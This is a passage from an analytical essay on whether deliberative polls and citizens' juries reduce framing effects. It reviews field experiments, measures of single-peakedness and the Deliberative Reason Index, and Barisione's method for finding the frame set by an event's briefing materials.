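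In the town considering street cameras, jurors' backgrounds could reduce the framing effect. Suppose 60% of residents would approve the cameras after reading a booklet about crime and 40% after reading one about privacy. A jury of 25 that votes on its first impressions will approve them about 85% of the time with the crime booklet and 15% with the privacy booklet, a gap of 69 points. If five of the jurors know the issue well enough that neither booklet affects them, and each is equally likely to vote either way, the gap falls to about 58 points. If those five speak up and half of the other jurors also stop relying on the booklet and become equally likely to vote either way, it falls to about 31 points. That is less than half the original gap, but still larger than the 20-point gap among individual residents.

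## What moves opinion in a deliberative poll: the information, the discussion or the group?

A change of opinion in a deliberative poll could come from the briefing materials, the experts or the discussion. If the briefing materials cause most of the change, the organizers' selection of facts matters most. If discussion does, participants have more chance to correct that selection, for instance by raising a drawback that the materials left out. Participants normally get all three together, but a few field experiments have tried to separate their effects.

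### Two issues in opposite orders

In March 2002, 133 residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut spent a weekend discussing whether the regional airport should expand, maintain or end its passenger flights, and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. As Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) describe in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, the organizers sent everyone briefing materials on both issues and then randomly assigned participants to sixteen small groups. Eight groups, also picked at random, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon. The other eight did the reverse. On Sunday everyone returned to both issues. Participants answered the same questions by telephone before the event and on paper after the first session and at the end.

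The second questionnaire is the important one because, when participants answered it, the two halves differed by design only in the topic they had discussed that morning. Both had accepted the invitation, received the same materials, had time to talk to family and friends, and sat through a morning of moderated discussion with strangers. Each half could therefore serve as the control group for the other. If the people who had just discussed revenue sharing had moved further on that issue than the people who had discussed the airport, the session itself must have moved them.

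Farrar and colleagues scored opinion on each issue from −1 to 1. On revenue sharing, a higher score meant a stronger preference for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over full local control. The airport score compared support for expanding flights with support for ending them. The changes were as follows:

| | By the end of the first session | From then until Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| **Towards revenue sharing** | | |
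| Discussed it first | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Discussed it second | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| **Towards ending flights** | | |
| Discussed it first | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Discussed it second | 0.08 | −0.03 |

Opinion on revenue sharing changed a great deal in whichever half of the participants was discussing it, and during the first session it did not change at all in the other half. The share of participants whose rankings of the revenue-sharing options fitted a single common ordering, from local control to compulsory sharing, also rose from 52% to 80%.

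The airport result is much less clear. People who had not yet discussed the airport moved about half as far as people who had, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the remaining people discussed it on Saturday afternoon, their opinions barely changed. Most of the movement seems to have happened before the weekend, as people read the materials or talked about the issue at home.

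Farrar and colleagues think the airport was simply more familiar than revenue sharing. In the year before the event, the region's largest newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Participants also knew more about the airport at the start, correctly answering 39% of the factual questions about it and 25% of those about revenue sharing. People who have already heard the main arguments have less to learn from a morning of discussion, or may be too set in their views to change them.

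This is plausible, but two issues are too few to establish it, since the airport and revenue sharing differ in many ways besides newspaper coverage. The airport estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% margin that runs from a small effect in the wrong direction to about 0.27, nearly as large as the effect on revenue sharing. If familiarity is the explanation, discussion will have the most influence on the issues people have heard least about, where they are also least able to notice what the organizers left out.

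New Haven is also an imperfect test of the briefing materials. People who had received the revenue-sharing materials but not yet discussed the issue improved by only 6 percentage points on the factual questions about it, while those who had discussed it improved by 40. Many participants may not have read the booklet closely. Each session also combined small-group conversation with questions to a panel of experts, and Farrar and colleagues leave open which of these mattered more. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about framing, because the organizers choose the experts. The moderators also tried to get groups to consider all the arguments in the briefing, so much of the booklet's influence may have come through the discussion.

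The experiment varied one of the organizers' choices, the order of the issues. On revenue sharing versus local control, the two halves finished within 0.02 points of each other, so the order made little difference. On the airport they finished 0.19 points apart, but they had started 0.08 apart, and the rest of the gap is within the margin of error. These results are mildly reassuring about order, but the experiment did not vary how the issues were described.

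### A video, with and without two days of deliberation

An experiment in Tanzania made sure that people saw the information. The country had discovered natural gas off its southern coast in 2010 and had to decide whether to export it and how to spend the money. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues polled 2,001 adults from across the country in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (2020; journal version, *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse*, 2022).

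The researchers selected 702 of these people at random to watch a video of about thirty minutes on the gas discovery and the arguments for and against various policies. Politicians from all three major parties, industry representatives and civil society leaders had contributed to the script and approved it. The researchers then invited a random 401 of the 702 to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, and 370 came. They discussed gas policy in groups of about fifteen and questioned experts between discussions. Some weeks later, interviewers reached 93% of the whole sample by telephone.

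The table below gives the estimated effects in standard deviations, compared with people in places where nobody saw the video. The right-hand column covers everyone invited to the event, including the few who stayed at home.

| Outcome | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for cash payments to households | −0.01 | −0.29 |
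| Support for social services over infrastructure | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge of the gas discovery | 0.13 | 0.33 |

People who watched the video learned something about the gas, but the video had no detectable effect on what they wanted done with it. On most of the policy questions, an effect of up to roughly 0.15 in either direction is hard to rule out. People who also deliberated changed their views on exports, cash payments and social services, and there is weaker evidence that they changed their views on transparency.

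Sandefur and colleagues attribute these changes to "deliberation per se", but their design doesn't isolate deliberation. The event added two days of attention to a half-hour video, and those days included experts as well as conversation. Participants also seem to have learned more than people who only watched the video. Sandefur and colleagues describe the two gains in knowledge as statistically indistinguishable, but 0.33 and 0.13 are about two and a half standard errors apart if the estimates are treated as independent. The experiment is good evidence that a short balanced video cannot replace a deliberative poll. It can't show what would happen if people spent two days talking without the experts, or listening to the experts without talking to each other.

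There is some evidence that participants did not simply adopt expert opinion. Standard economic advice at the time favoured saving much of the revenue from a gas discovery, but both before and after the event participants wanted to spend it. Sandefur and colleagues also surveyed 124 members of the Tanzanian elite, recruited from government, universities, development banks and non-governmental organizations. Deliberation moved participants further from elite opinion on exporting gas, which this group favoured less than the public did, but closer to it on cash payments.

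Even so, people can disagree with the experts and still accept their choice of questions. The researchers had chosen the topics together with experts and political leaders in Dar es Salaam. A participant who thought the main issue was drilling's effect on coastal fishing villages could have said so in a group, but none of the five policy scores would have recorded it.

The wording of the questions also made a difference. When interviewers asked how important it was to give some of the money directly to households, deliberators were slightly favourable on average (0.03 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5). When the question set cash payments against government spending on public needs, the same people were clearly opposed (−0.31). The gap was 0.34 among those invited to deliberate and 0.39 in the control group. A person can consistently want a little cash for households and still prefer public services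 when forced to choose, so this is not a framing effect in the strict sense. But a report on the event could have described the public as mildly in favour of cash payments or firmly against them, and two days of deliberation had done little to narrow that gap.

### Talking compared with thinking alone

To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to give everyone the same information and make sure that those who don't talk still think about it. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) came closest to this in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, a study of 402 constituents of two US senators. Some participants discussed immigration reform online by text, in groups of two to nine, for 45 minutes to an hour. Others went through the same videos, options and trade-offs alone, using a questionnaire that was hard to rush through. A control group had access to the same material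 but could skip it.

People who talked were more satisfied with the experience than those who reflected alone. They were also more likely to feel that they had learned something or changed their minds. The gain over the control group was 9 percentage points for discussion and 5 for individual reflection. Factual knowledge rose by 4 points with discussion and 7 with reflection, but this difference was not significant.

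Conversation therefore seems to add something that reading and reflection do not, at least in how people see their own opinions. Minozzi and colleagues did not compare the policies that the groups supported afterward, so their results cannot show whether conversation led people to different policies than reflection would have. People can feel that their minds have changed even when their opinions moved exactly as the materials suggested.

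Minozzi and colleagues cite a citizens' jury studied by Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, in which attitudes changed most before the jurors began to deliberate as a group. That study had no control group, so it is weaker evidence than the New Haven or Tanzania studies, but its result resembles the airport result. The relative importance of information and discussion probably varies between issues and may depend on how much of the expert evidence comes before the group talks.

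### Does it matter who is in the group?

Participants might also change their minds because of the particular people in their group. Someone placed in a group that mostly favours free trade may move towards that view, either because more people are there to argue for it or because disagreeing is uncomfortable. If so, the result of a deliberative poll would depend partly on how participants happened to be grouped.

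The largest test of whether a group's composition affects its members' opinions took place at three sets of deliberative polls in the United States in 2004 and 2005. *Does Discussion Group Composition Affect Policy Preferences?* (Farrar, Green and colleagues, 2009) analyses the results. The polls involved 3,128 people in 330 groups, according to *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized evaluations. Because people were randomly assigned to groups, some groups happened to lean further in one direction than others, and the researchers could check whether members of those groups ended up with different opinions.

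The group's initial opinion affected individual opinion on only 4 of 34 questions. If the researchers used the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results on average, and four or more about 9% of the time if the questions were independent. The second and third experiments also varied the size of the groups, whether members saw each other's survey answers, and whether the moderator took an active or passive role. According to J-PAL, none of these affected individual opinions.

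Sandefur and colleagues ran a similar test in Tanzania and found no sign that the initial views of other group members mattered, although their estimates are too noisy to exclude a moderate effect. Their estimate for facilitators was more precise. When a facilitator's own opinion was one unit higher, participants' final opinions were about 0.02 units higher, with a margin of 0.05 either way.

These results are compatible with the laboratory experiments in which mixed groups behaved differently from same-frame groups. Random assignment produces fairly similar groups. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the averages of groups of ten will have a standard deviation of only about 8. Druckman and Nelson created a much sharper contrast between groups. The American polls also measured members' opinions rather than their frames, and people who disagree about a policy can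 still share a frame.

The absence of a group effect suggests that deliberative polls are reliable, in that reshuffling the groups would give about the same result. It is less reassuring about the influence of the organizer frame. If opinion moves in much the same way whoever is in the room, the cause must be something the groups share. It could be arguments that ordinary people raise wherever they discuss the issue, in which case participants are contributing a good deal. It could also be the booklet, agenda and questionnaire, which are the same for every group. Experiments on group composition cannot separate these explanations.

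### What lasts after the weekend

Fishkin's team held a deliberative poll called America in One Room in Dallas in September 2019 and followed its participants for more than a year. In the poll, 523 registered voters discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, while a control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions without attending. Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals at the start, and the two parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of those 26.

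Ten months later, much of the change had disappeared. Participants had moved back towards their starting scores on a liberal-to-conservative scale that combined the 26 divisive questions. Compared with the control group, they showed no clear lasting change in policy opinions.

Participants' later reversion does not prove that the materials had only imposed a temporary frame, like the news article on campaign finance whose effect disappeared within ten days, because people can forget good reasons too. Participants went home to their usual news sources and a bitter presidential campaign, and probably forgot many of the arguments they had found convincing in Dallas. Fishkin's team argues that the reversion does not undermine a public consultation, which needs to capture what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable, but it also means that many participants may no longer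 hold the considered opinion on record by the time a government acts on it.

The event seems to have had a more lasting effect on political behaviour. Shortly before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Participants were also following the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their opinions were worth listening to. The researchers argue that the weekend made participants more interested in politics, which affected whether they voted, and that the shift in policy opinions during the weekend affected whom they supported.

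This explanation depends on intermediate steps that nobody assigned at random, as did Druckman and Nelson's account of how their articles worked. People willing to spend a long weekend discussing politics may also differ from a control group in ways the surveys did not measure, although the two groups were similar on most of the traits the researchers checked.

The makeup of the policy score has more bearing on framing. Participants moved right on the economy and left on the other four topics, for an overall shift to the left. With more questions on the economy and fewer on immigration, the same people might have moved right overall. The direction of the overall shift therefore depended partly on what the organizers had put on the agenda, even if every discussion was balanced.

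### No rival briefings

The New Haven experiment varied the order of two issues, the Tanzania experiment varied whether people deliberated after a video, and the American polls varied the groups and how they worked. Each provides some evidence about which parts of a deliberative poll move opinion, but they don't measure F, the difference that another reasonable presentation would have made, because none of them randomly assigned participants to rival briefings on the same issue or to different wordings of the final questions.

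A control group does not fill this gap. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a deliberative poll in which participants became more supportive of using artificial intelligence in public services after learning about three applications: refugee reallocation, a welfare-to-work programme and parole. The poll had a control group, but support might have risen less, or fallen, if the organizers had chosen other applications, such as police surveillance or benefit fraud detection.

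Organizers have a practical reason not to run the missing experiment. Farrar and colleagues point out that if participants have substantially different experiences, only some receive the best available version of the event, which shrinks the sample for estimating considered public opinion. They liked the New Haven design because everyone eventually deliberated on both issues, so the experiment took nothing away from the public consultation.

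This objection is strongest when one briefing is clearly better than the other. If an advisory board with varied views would approve either of two booklets, neither half of the sample gets an inferior event. And if the halves reach the same conclusion, the organizers can combine them and report a result they have better reason to trust. The objection hardly applies to the final questionnaire, because every participant has already had the full weekend by the time it is handed out on Sunday afternoon. Organizers could print it in two wordings and distribute them at random.

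## If opinions become more orderly, are they freer of framing?

The field experiments on deliberative polls did not compare rival briefings, so they did not measure F. Two other research programmes have looked for signs of good judgment in the opinions themselves. One examines whether participants' rankings of the options fit a common pattern, and the other examines whether people with similar reasons end up with similar preferences. Both find that opinions usually become more orderly after discussion. Opinions would be expected to change this way if people stopped relying on slogans and thought the issue through, but the same change could happen if everyone adopted the same frame.

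### Rankings that fit on one line

Suppose a town can afford one measure to make its streets safer: better lighting, cameras or extra police patrols. Three residents rank them as follows:

- Ana: lighting, cameras, patrols
- Ben: cameras, patrols, lighting
- Carla: patrols, lighting, cameras

Ana and Carla prefer lighting to cameras, Ana and Ben prefer cameras to patrols, and Ben and Carla prefer patrols to lighting. Every measure loses to another by two votes to one. This majority cycle gives a lot of power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the council puts lighting against cameras and then the winner against patrols, patrols win. If it starts with lighting against patrols, cameras win.

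William Riker thought that cycles undermined the idea of a majority will. Unanimity would remove them, but the philosopher Christian List points out that a group doesn't need to go that far. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked preferences are enough. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in one order so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. People can still disagree completely about which option is best. If their number is odd, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option in a one-to-one vote.

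Large groups rarely fit a single line perfectly. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, therefore measured how close they come:

S = m / n

Here n is the number of people and m is the largest number whose rankings fit the same line. To find m, one tries every line and keeps the one that fits the most people. Ana and Ben both fit the line lighting–cameras–patrols. Carla does not, because she ranks cameras below lighting even though cameras are closer to patrols, her favourite. No other line fits all three residents, so S is 2/3. This is the lowest possible value for three options if nobody is indifferent between any of them. The minimum is 1/3 for four options and 2/15 for five. In simulated groups of 101 people choosing among three options, List and colleagues found that the higher S was, the more likely there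 was to be a majority winner.

List and colleagues then calculated S before and after nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues. Texas electricity companies had commissioned six of the polls, which asked how the companies should meet demand and, in three cases, which broader goals mattered most. The others dealt with the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and the airport and tax sharing in New Haven. They sorted the issues by salience, meaning how much public attention each had already received.

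| Salience | Issues | Average S before | Average S after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Electricity policies (six polls), tax sharing | 0.49 | 0.63 | +0.14 |
| Moderate | Electricity goals (three polls) | 0.31 | 0.42 | +0.12 |
| High | Australian head of state, British monarchy, New Haven airport | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.01 |

The increase was statistically significant for nine of the thirteen issues, by the approximate tests that List and colleagues could run. It was largest for tax sharing, where the options have an obvious order, from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to compulsory sharing.

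As their opinions became more orderly, participants often agreed less about what to do. By List and colleagues' measure, agreement on first choices fell on nine of the thirteen issues.

All thirteen issues already had a majority winner before deliberation, so we can learn less about cycles from these results than one might expect. Deliberation did not end a cycle in any of these groups, though it probably made one less likely.

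It is also unclear why nothing changed on the highly salient issues. List and colleagues suggest that the public had already discussed them, so the weekend could add little. But all three issues had only three options, which makes a high S easy to reach. After their adjustment for this, the salient issues begin only about 27% of the way from the minimum to a perfect fit, compared with 23% for the low-salience ones, so there was plenty of room for improvement. With only three salient issues, the pattern could be due to chance, or it could mean that people are slow to give up views they have held for years.

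List and colleagues also divided participants on ten of the issues by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. S rose by an average of 0.15 in the more knowledgeable half and 0.05 in the other. On the salient issues, it rose by 0.08 in the more knowledgeable half and fell by 0.11 in the other. In Australia and on the New Haven airport, S fell partly because the best line for the less knowledgeable half had changed, while many of its members still held rankings that fitted the old one.

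### Agreement on what the issue is about

John Dryzek and Christian List offered an explanation for this kind of order in 2003. They argued that discussion can produce meta-agreement, which is agreement on what an issue is about, without agreement on what to do. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, break the argument into three steps:

1. People who have to justify their preferences to others settle on a common dimension for the choice, such as cost against environmental protection.
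2. They agree where the options lie on it. Coal is cheap and dirty, gas costs more and pollutes less, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still.
3. Each person picks a favourite point on the line and likes the other options less the further they are from it.

If all three steps happen, preferences are single-peaked and majorities cannot cycle. People need not be conscious of the process or change their values. Someone who cares mostly about electricity bills and someone who cares mostly about clean air can both come to see the choice as a trade-off between lower bills and cleaner air.

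Ottonelli and Porello accept that discussion may make preferences single-peaked, but they doubt that meta-agreement is a likely or good way to get there. To reach meta-agreement, a group that decides a policy is a matter of fairness versus productivity must also mean the same thing by "fairness", treat the two values as opposites, and agree on the facts about which option does more for each. Much political argument is about these questions. Supporters of gender equality, for example, disagree about whether separate retirement ages for men and women promote it.

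A group can sometimes agree on a policy more easily than on what the policy is about. Ottonelli and Porello point out that different strands of feminism and liberalism have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while holding very different ideas of an equal society. Requiring them to settle on one idea first would have made agreement harder and their views less varied.

Ottonelli and Porello also worry about people whose rankings do not fit the shared dimension. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla agree to treat street safety as a question of how much to spend. Lighting is the cheapest measure, cameras cost more, and patrols cost the most. Carla likes patrols best but prefers lighting to cameras, perhaps because she does not want to be filmed. Judged by spending alone, her ranking seems contradictory. On Dryzek and List's account, someone who has really accepted the dimension and the facts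 but still ranks the options this way is being irrational. Ottonelli and Porello think it is more natural to conclude that the group never fully agreed on the dimension. Carla's ranking is then useful evidence that the group has left something out, and a process that encourages her to make it fit would lose that evidence.

Order can also arise without anyone sharing a view of the issue. People may copy the ranking of a party or public figure they trust, and if politicians' rankings fit a line, their followers' rankings will too. List and colleagues think the results for knowledge count against this explanation, because people who were copying would not need to learn much. Their argument is reasonable, but it does not rule out the organizers' influence. The people who learned most at the event had probably also paid most attention to its materials, and so had the best chance to pick up the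 organizers' way of dividing the issue.

Computer simulations show another route to order. In the model of Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated people take turns announcing their rankings, and everyone else moves some of the way towards each one. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, sets out the rule. A listener adopts the new ranking that makes this quantity as small as possible:

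√(b × (distance from own ranking)² + (1 − b) × (distance from announced ranking)²)

The number b, between 0 and 1, is the listener's bias towards their own opinion. One way to measure the distance between two rankings is to count the pairs of options that they put in opposite orders. Suppose Carla ranks patrols first, then lighting, then cameras, and hears Ana announce lighting, cameras, patrols. They disagree on two pairs. The ranking lighting, patrols, cameras differs from each of theirs by one pair. If b is 0.5, Carla adopts it, but if b is above 0.75, she keeps her own ranking.

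Rafiee Rad and Roy found that such exchanges tended to bring groups closer to single-plateaued preferences, a version of single-peaked preferences that allows several equal favourites. But when people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. Both results held whether or not the group reached meta-agreement.

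Carla hears no arguments in this model. Sahrani observes that its agents only announce preferences and have no beliefs about how the problem is structured. Sahrani then built a different model in which agents also exchange views about where candidates stand on several policies. It also reduced cycles and brought preferences closer to a single line. A rise in S could therefore reflect a shared understanding of the issue or people just compromising. A simulation cannot show which happened in New Haven or Texas.

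### How a shared line can pick the winner

Whatever produces the order, the choice of line can matter a great deal. If the organizers present street safety as a question of spending, they order the measures from cheapest to most expensive: lighting, cameras, patrols. Ana's and Ben's rankings already fit this line, but Carla, who wants the most expensive measure, moves cameras above lighting. If the organizers present street safety as a question of privacy, they order the measures from least to most intrusive: lighting, patrols, cameras. Ben's and Carla's original rankings fit this line, but Ana, who wants the least intrusive measure, moves patrols above cameras.

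| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Majority winner | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | lighting, cameras, patrols | cameras, patrols, lighting | patrols, lighting, cameras | none | 2/3 |
| Presented as spending | lighting, cameras, patrols | cameras, patrols, lighting | patrols, cameras, lighting | cameras | 1 |
| Presented as privacy | lighting, patrols, cameras | cameras, patrols, lighting | patrols, lighting, cameras | patrols | 1 |

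In both versions, everyone kept their first choice and one person swapped their second and third choices to fit the line. The cycle disappeared and S rose to its maximum, but cameras win in one version and patrols in the other. When three people each have a different favourite, the measure the organizers put in the middle of the line wins, so putting lighting there would make lighting win.

Riker described two ways to manipulate a group's decision. When majority preferences form a cycle, someone can change the result by choosing the order of the votes. Someone can also change it by shifting the dimension on which people judge the options. Arranging the options along one shared dimension protects the group against the first kind of manipulation, but it may make the second easier, because everyone now relies on a dimension that somebody had to choose.

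A good reply to this example is that the three residents had no majority winner to begin with. Each measure was as defensible as the others, so the organizers broke a tie and did not overrule anyone. Participants can also question an openly stated dimension more easily than the order in which a chairperson calls the votes, but only if they know that another dimension was possible.

Organizers also have less freedom in practice than the example suggests. After the New Haven event, 23 people ranked local control of taxes first, 51 voluntary agreements, 44 state incentives and 12 compulsory sharing. If everyone's full ranking fitted that natural order, voluntary agreements would beat incentives by 74 votes to 56. If voluntary agreements and incentives swapped places in the order, incentives would win by 67 to 63 with the same first choices. But few people would accept that state incentives lie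 between local control and voluntary agreements, so an organizer would struggle to impose this order. The danger is greater when several orders are equally natural, as they are for lighting, cameras and patrols.

An option also wins on any line if it is the favourite of more than half the participants. After deliberation, one option had such a majority on six of List and colleagues' thirteen issues, counting only people with a single favourite. On the other seven, a different line could in principle have changed the winner.

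In Australia, both the line and the winner changed. Before the event, the best line put a directly elected president in the middle, between a president appointed by parliament and the Queen, and the directly elected president was the majority winner. Afterwards, the appointed president was in the middle and won. Neither the line nor the winner changed among 227 people who were interviewed again but had not attended, and both were the same as before the event in a fresh sample of 3,439 voters after the referendum. The event therefore seems to have changed both. But the share of participants who liked the appointed president best had risen from 21% to 64%, so that option would have won even if it had not been in the middle. Participants had changed their minds about the options themselves, for reasons that S does not measure.

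The best line changed on eight of the thirteen issues, so discussion evidently did more than bring more people to an ordering the public already shared. The new orderings may have come from participants working out a better account of the issue as they talked, or from the briefing, and S is the same in either case.

### Reasons that match preferences

Placing the options on a line doesn't show why people rank them as they do. The Deliberative Reason Index takes their reasons into account. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that the more similarly two people see an issue, the more similarly they should rank the options for dealing with it.

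Participants privately sort about 20 to 40 statements on the issue, from those they most agree with to those they most disagree with. The statements come from real public debate and include values as well as claims of fact. Participants also rank a small set of policy options. For every pair of people, the researchers then calculate two correlations: r for how similarly they sorted the statements, and q for how similarly they ranked the options. Both run from −1 to 1. If a pair's reasons and preferences fit perfectly, r equals q. On a graph of q against r, such a pair lies on the diagonal, and the distance of any other pair from the diagonal is

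d = |r − q| / √2

If two people have an r of 0.6 and a q of 0.6, d is zero. If they agree just as much on reasons but rank the options quite differently, with a q of −0.2, d is about 0.57. Two people with an r of −0.5 and a q of −0.5 disagree about nearly everything, but their d is also zero because their different preferences match their different reasons. Consensus alone therefore does not raise the index. Niemeyer and colleagues combine the distances into a score for each person and then for the group. Smaller distances give a higher score, random answers give a score near zero, and most groups score between 0 and 1.

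They calculated the index for 19 forums in Western countries, 17 with ordinary citizens and two with stakeholders. It rose in 16 of them, and taking part raised it by about 0.11 on average. In a Swedish study, Uppsala Speaks, the index improved substantially in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the questionnaires.

Preparing the group mattered most. The index rose more where organizers began by building trust and norms, and especially where participants worked out their own principles for the discussion. Such preparation helped most on complex issues. More days of discussion did not raise the index. On complex issues, a close link to a real decision may have lowered it. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this to people arguing strategically for the option they wanted.

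The analysis covers 387 of the 722 people who deliberated. If those who found the event confusing were less likely to complete the questionnaires, the gains would look too large. Information also raises the index somewhat, and its effect is hard to separate from that of discussion, although Niemeyer and colleagues find that formal deliberation has at least as strong an effect.

### The jury on the Bloomfield Track

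One of the 19 forums comes closer than any other field case to showing that deliberation can undo framing. It was a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, which runs through the Daintree rainforest, a World Heritage area in Far North Queensland, and had long been the subject of a political dispute over whether to develop it. The twelve jurors considered five options: pave the track, upgrade it to a dirt road for ordinary cars, leave it as it was for four-wheel drives, stabilize its worst spots, or close it and restore the land. They also sorted statements, such as claims that paving would benefit the environment, that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs, and that the track's most important use was for tourism.

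The index rose from −0.07 at the start, about what random answers would give, to 0.49 at the end. When the jurors arrived, they already agreed a fair amount about the considerations, but their rankings of the options did not reflect this. By the end, they agreed on the options about as much as on the considerations.

Niemeyer, who had set out this interpretation in a 2011 article, blames the public debate. Environmental and pro-development campaigners had both used what Niemeyer and colleagues call "strategic political language", including misleading claims that drew attention to a few symbols of the conflict. People took sides based on these symbols, and much else they cared about had little influence on what they wanted done. Niemeyer and colleagues write that deliberation "dissolved sectarian framings", as the jury gave people a chance to examine the claims and take the neglected considerations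 into account.

On this account, the jurors already shared many concerns and did not need new values. Discussion allowed those concerns to shape their preferences. This is the most attractive form of the optimistic claim about deliberation, and it fits the experiments in which people who had seen different frames talked to each other. It also goes further than those experiments in one way, because the jurors' frames came from a real political campaign, whereas Druckman and Nelson's participants had read theirs a few minutes earlier.

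One jury may be only limited support for the claim. Niemeyer and colleagues call this jury an extreme case, and the Uppsala groups, which they consider more typical, started with a much higher index.

An index near zero also has more than one possible cause. Campaign symbols could have distorted the jurors' rankings, but people who had never thought carefully about five options for a road might produce equally scattered rankings. The index cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the argument that symbols distorted the rankings depends on Niemeyer's interpretation of the dispute.

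The frames that lost influence were also those of the campaigners, not the organizers, whose five options all concerned the physical state of the track. None limited how many vehicles could use it, for example, so a juror who thought traffic was the real problem could not have expressed this in the ranking.

### Order inside the organizers' frame

A group can score perfectly on the index and still be influenced by the organizers' framing. Suppose, in the town that is considering cameras, one group reads the booklet about crime and another the booklet about privacy. People in the first group come to differ only in how much they worry about crime, people in the second only in how much they worry about being watched, and everyone ranks the options accordingly. Reasons and preferences then match for every pair in both groups. Average support for the cameras could still be 70 in one group and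 50 in the other, which would make F 20 points, as large as it was without discussion.

If "pave the track" and "close the track" were swapped in every Bloomfield juror's final ranking, the jury's advice on paving and closure would be reversed, but the index would still be 0.49. The correlation between any two jurors would stay the same because both rankings would have changed in the same way. The index compares jurors with each other and does not measure whether a particular reason supports a particular option. Niemeyer and colleagues designed it this way so that researchers would not have to judge which conclusions were right. As a result, the index could fail to detect a briefing that misled all the jurors in the same direction.

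Order can also increase because people leave. In another of the 19 forums, on climate change, the most committed sceptics left when they realized that their views would not prevail, and the index improved afterwards. The sceptics may have been reasoning badly, as Niemeyer and colleagues believe, but a group that loses its dissenters becomes more orderly whether or not their objections had merit.

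Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that participants could unconsciously adopt an expert's framework, which could raise the index. They think this is unlikely, because the framework would have to be comprehensive and persuasive enough to win over people with diverse perspectives, who also hear advocates from different sides. In their own checks, they found no sign that expert framing drove the results. They also see nothing wrong with participants accepting an expert's framework after reflection.

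The index offers some protection against simple conformity. If group pressure pushed everyone towards the same option while their reasons stayed as different as before, q would rise but r would not, and the index would tend to fall. Participants also answer in private, so they gain nothing socially by conforming. And because the statements come from public debate, they can include considerations that the briefing neglected.

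These replies work best when the concern is an expert who argues for one side. They are weaker when all the witnesses share a list of options or a definition of the problem, because opposing advocates can disagree about everything else without questioning either. Participants' reflection is a good defence of an expert's framework only if they have seen a serious alternative to it.

Even so, orderly opinions make it easier to test for a suspected frame. If a council learns that residents chose cameras because they saw street safety as a question of spending, it can ask them to consider privacy and see whether they still want them. If the residents' rankings had no discernible pattern, the council would have much less idea what to ask.

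## Can the briefing materials become the new frame?

A town council can ask residents about privacy only if somebody notices that the booklet covered only crime. Mauro Barisione of the University of Milan thinks that often nobody will notice. In *Framing a Deliberation* (2012), he argues that a frame can steer a discussion, and even decide its result, when the procedure has no visible flaw, participants are unaware of the frame and organizers don't intend to favour one outcome.

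Barisione calls it manipulation when an organizer deliberately frames the issue. He does not think manipulation is necessarily more alarming than unintentional framing, since some frames go unnoticed only because they have come to seem natural. An advisory board might notice that an organizer has left out an inconvenient argument, but it is less likely to notice an assumption that the organizer, the board and the experts all share.

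According to Barisione, a frame begins with a definition of the problem, and the other parts of the frame tend to follow from it. Suppose a booklet on pensions defines the problem as too few workers supporting too many pensioners. The cause is then that people live longer and have fewer children, the burden comes from pensioners, and the obvious remedy is to retire later. Readers can conclude that people should retire later even if the booklet doesn't recommend it.

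Barisione takes an example from a study of a French citizens' conference on genetically modified food, where discussion tended to centre on national competition. Organizers of nine similar conferences elsewhere did not lead participants to consider a choice between options such as sustainable agriculture and local food security.

### Reading an event for its frame

In Barisione's method, deliberative frame analysis, the analyst uses records of the event. The analyst looks first at the setting: who organized and sponsored the event, where it took place, and which witnesses and experts spoke. These choices create what Barisione calls the meta-frame, the general context in which participants understand what they have come to do.

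The analyst then reads the information materials, starting with the title, opening statements and closing questions, then moving on to the facts, the policy options, and the arguments for and against each. At every step, the analyst looks for definitions, metaphors and loaded words that present the issue in a particular light.

Looking for a frame in the briefing materials means asking why these are the options and what the arguments on both sides have in common, whereas an ordinary check for balance compares the arguments on each side of an option.

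### Tomorrow's Europe

Barisione tried the method on Tomorrow's Europe, the first deliberative poll to cover the whole European Union. Over a weekend in October 2007, participants from all 27 member states met in the European Parliament building in Brussels to discuss subjects including pensions, foreign policy and the admission of new members. Barisione counts 367 participants, while Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gives 362 in *Tomorrow's Europe, the first EU-wide Deliberative Poll*.

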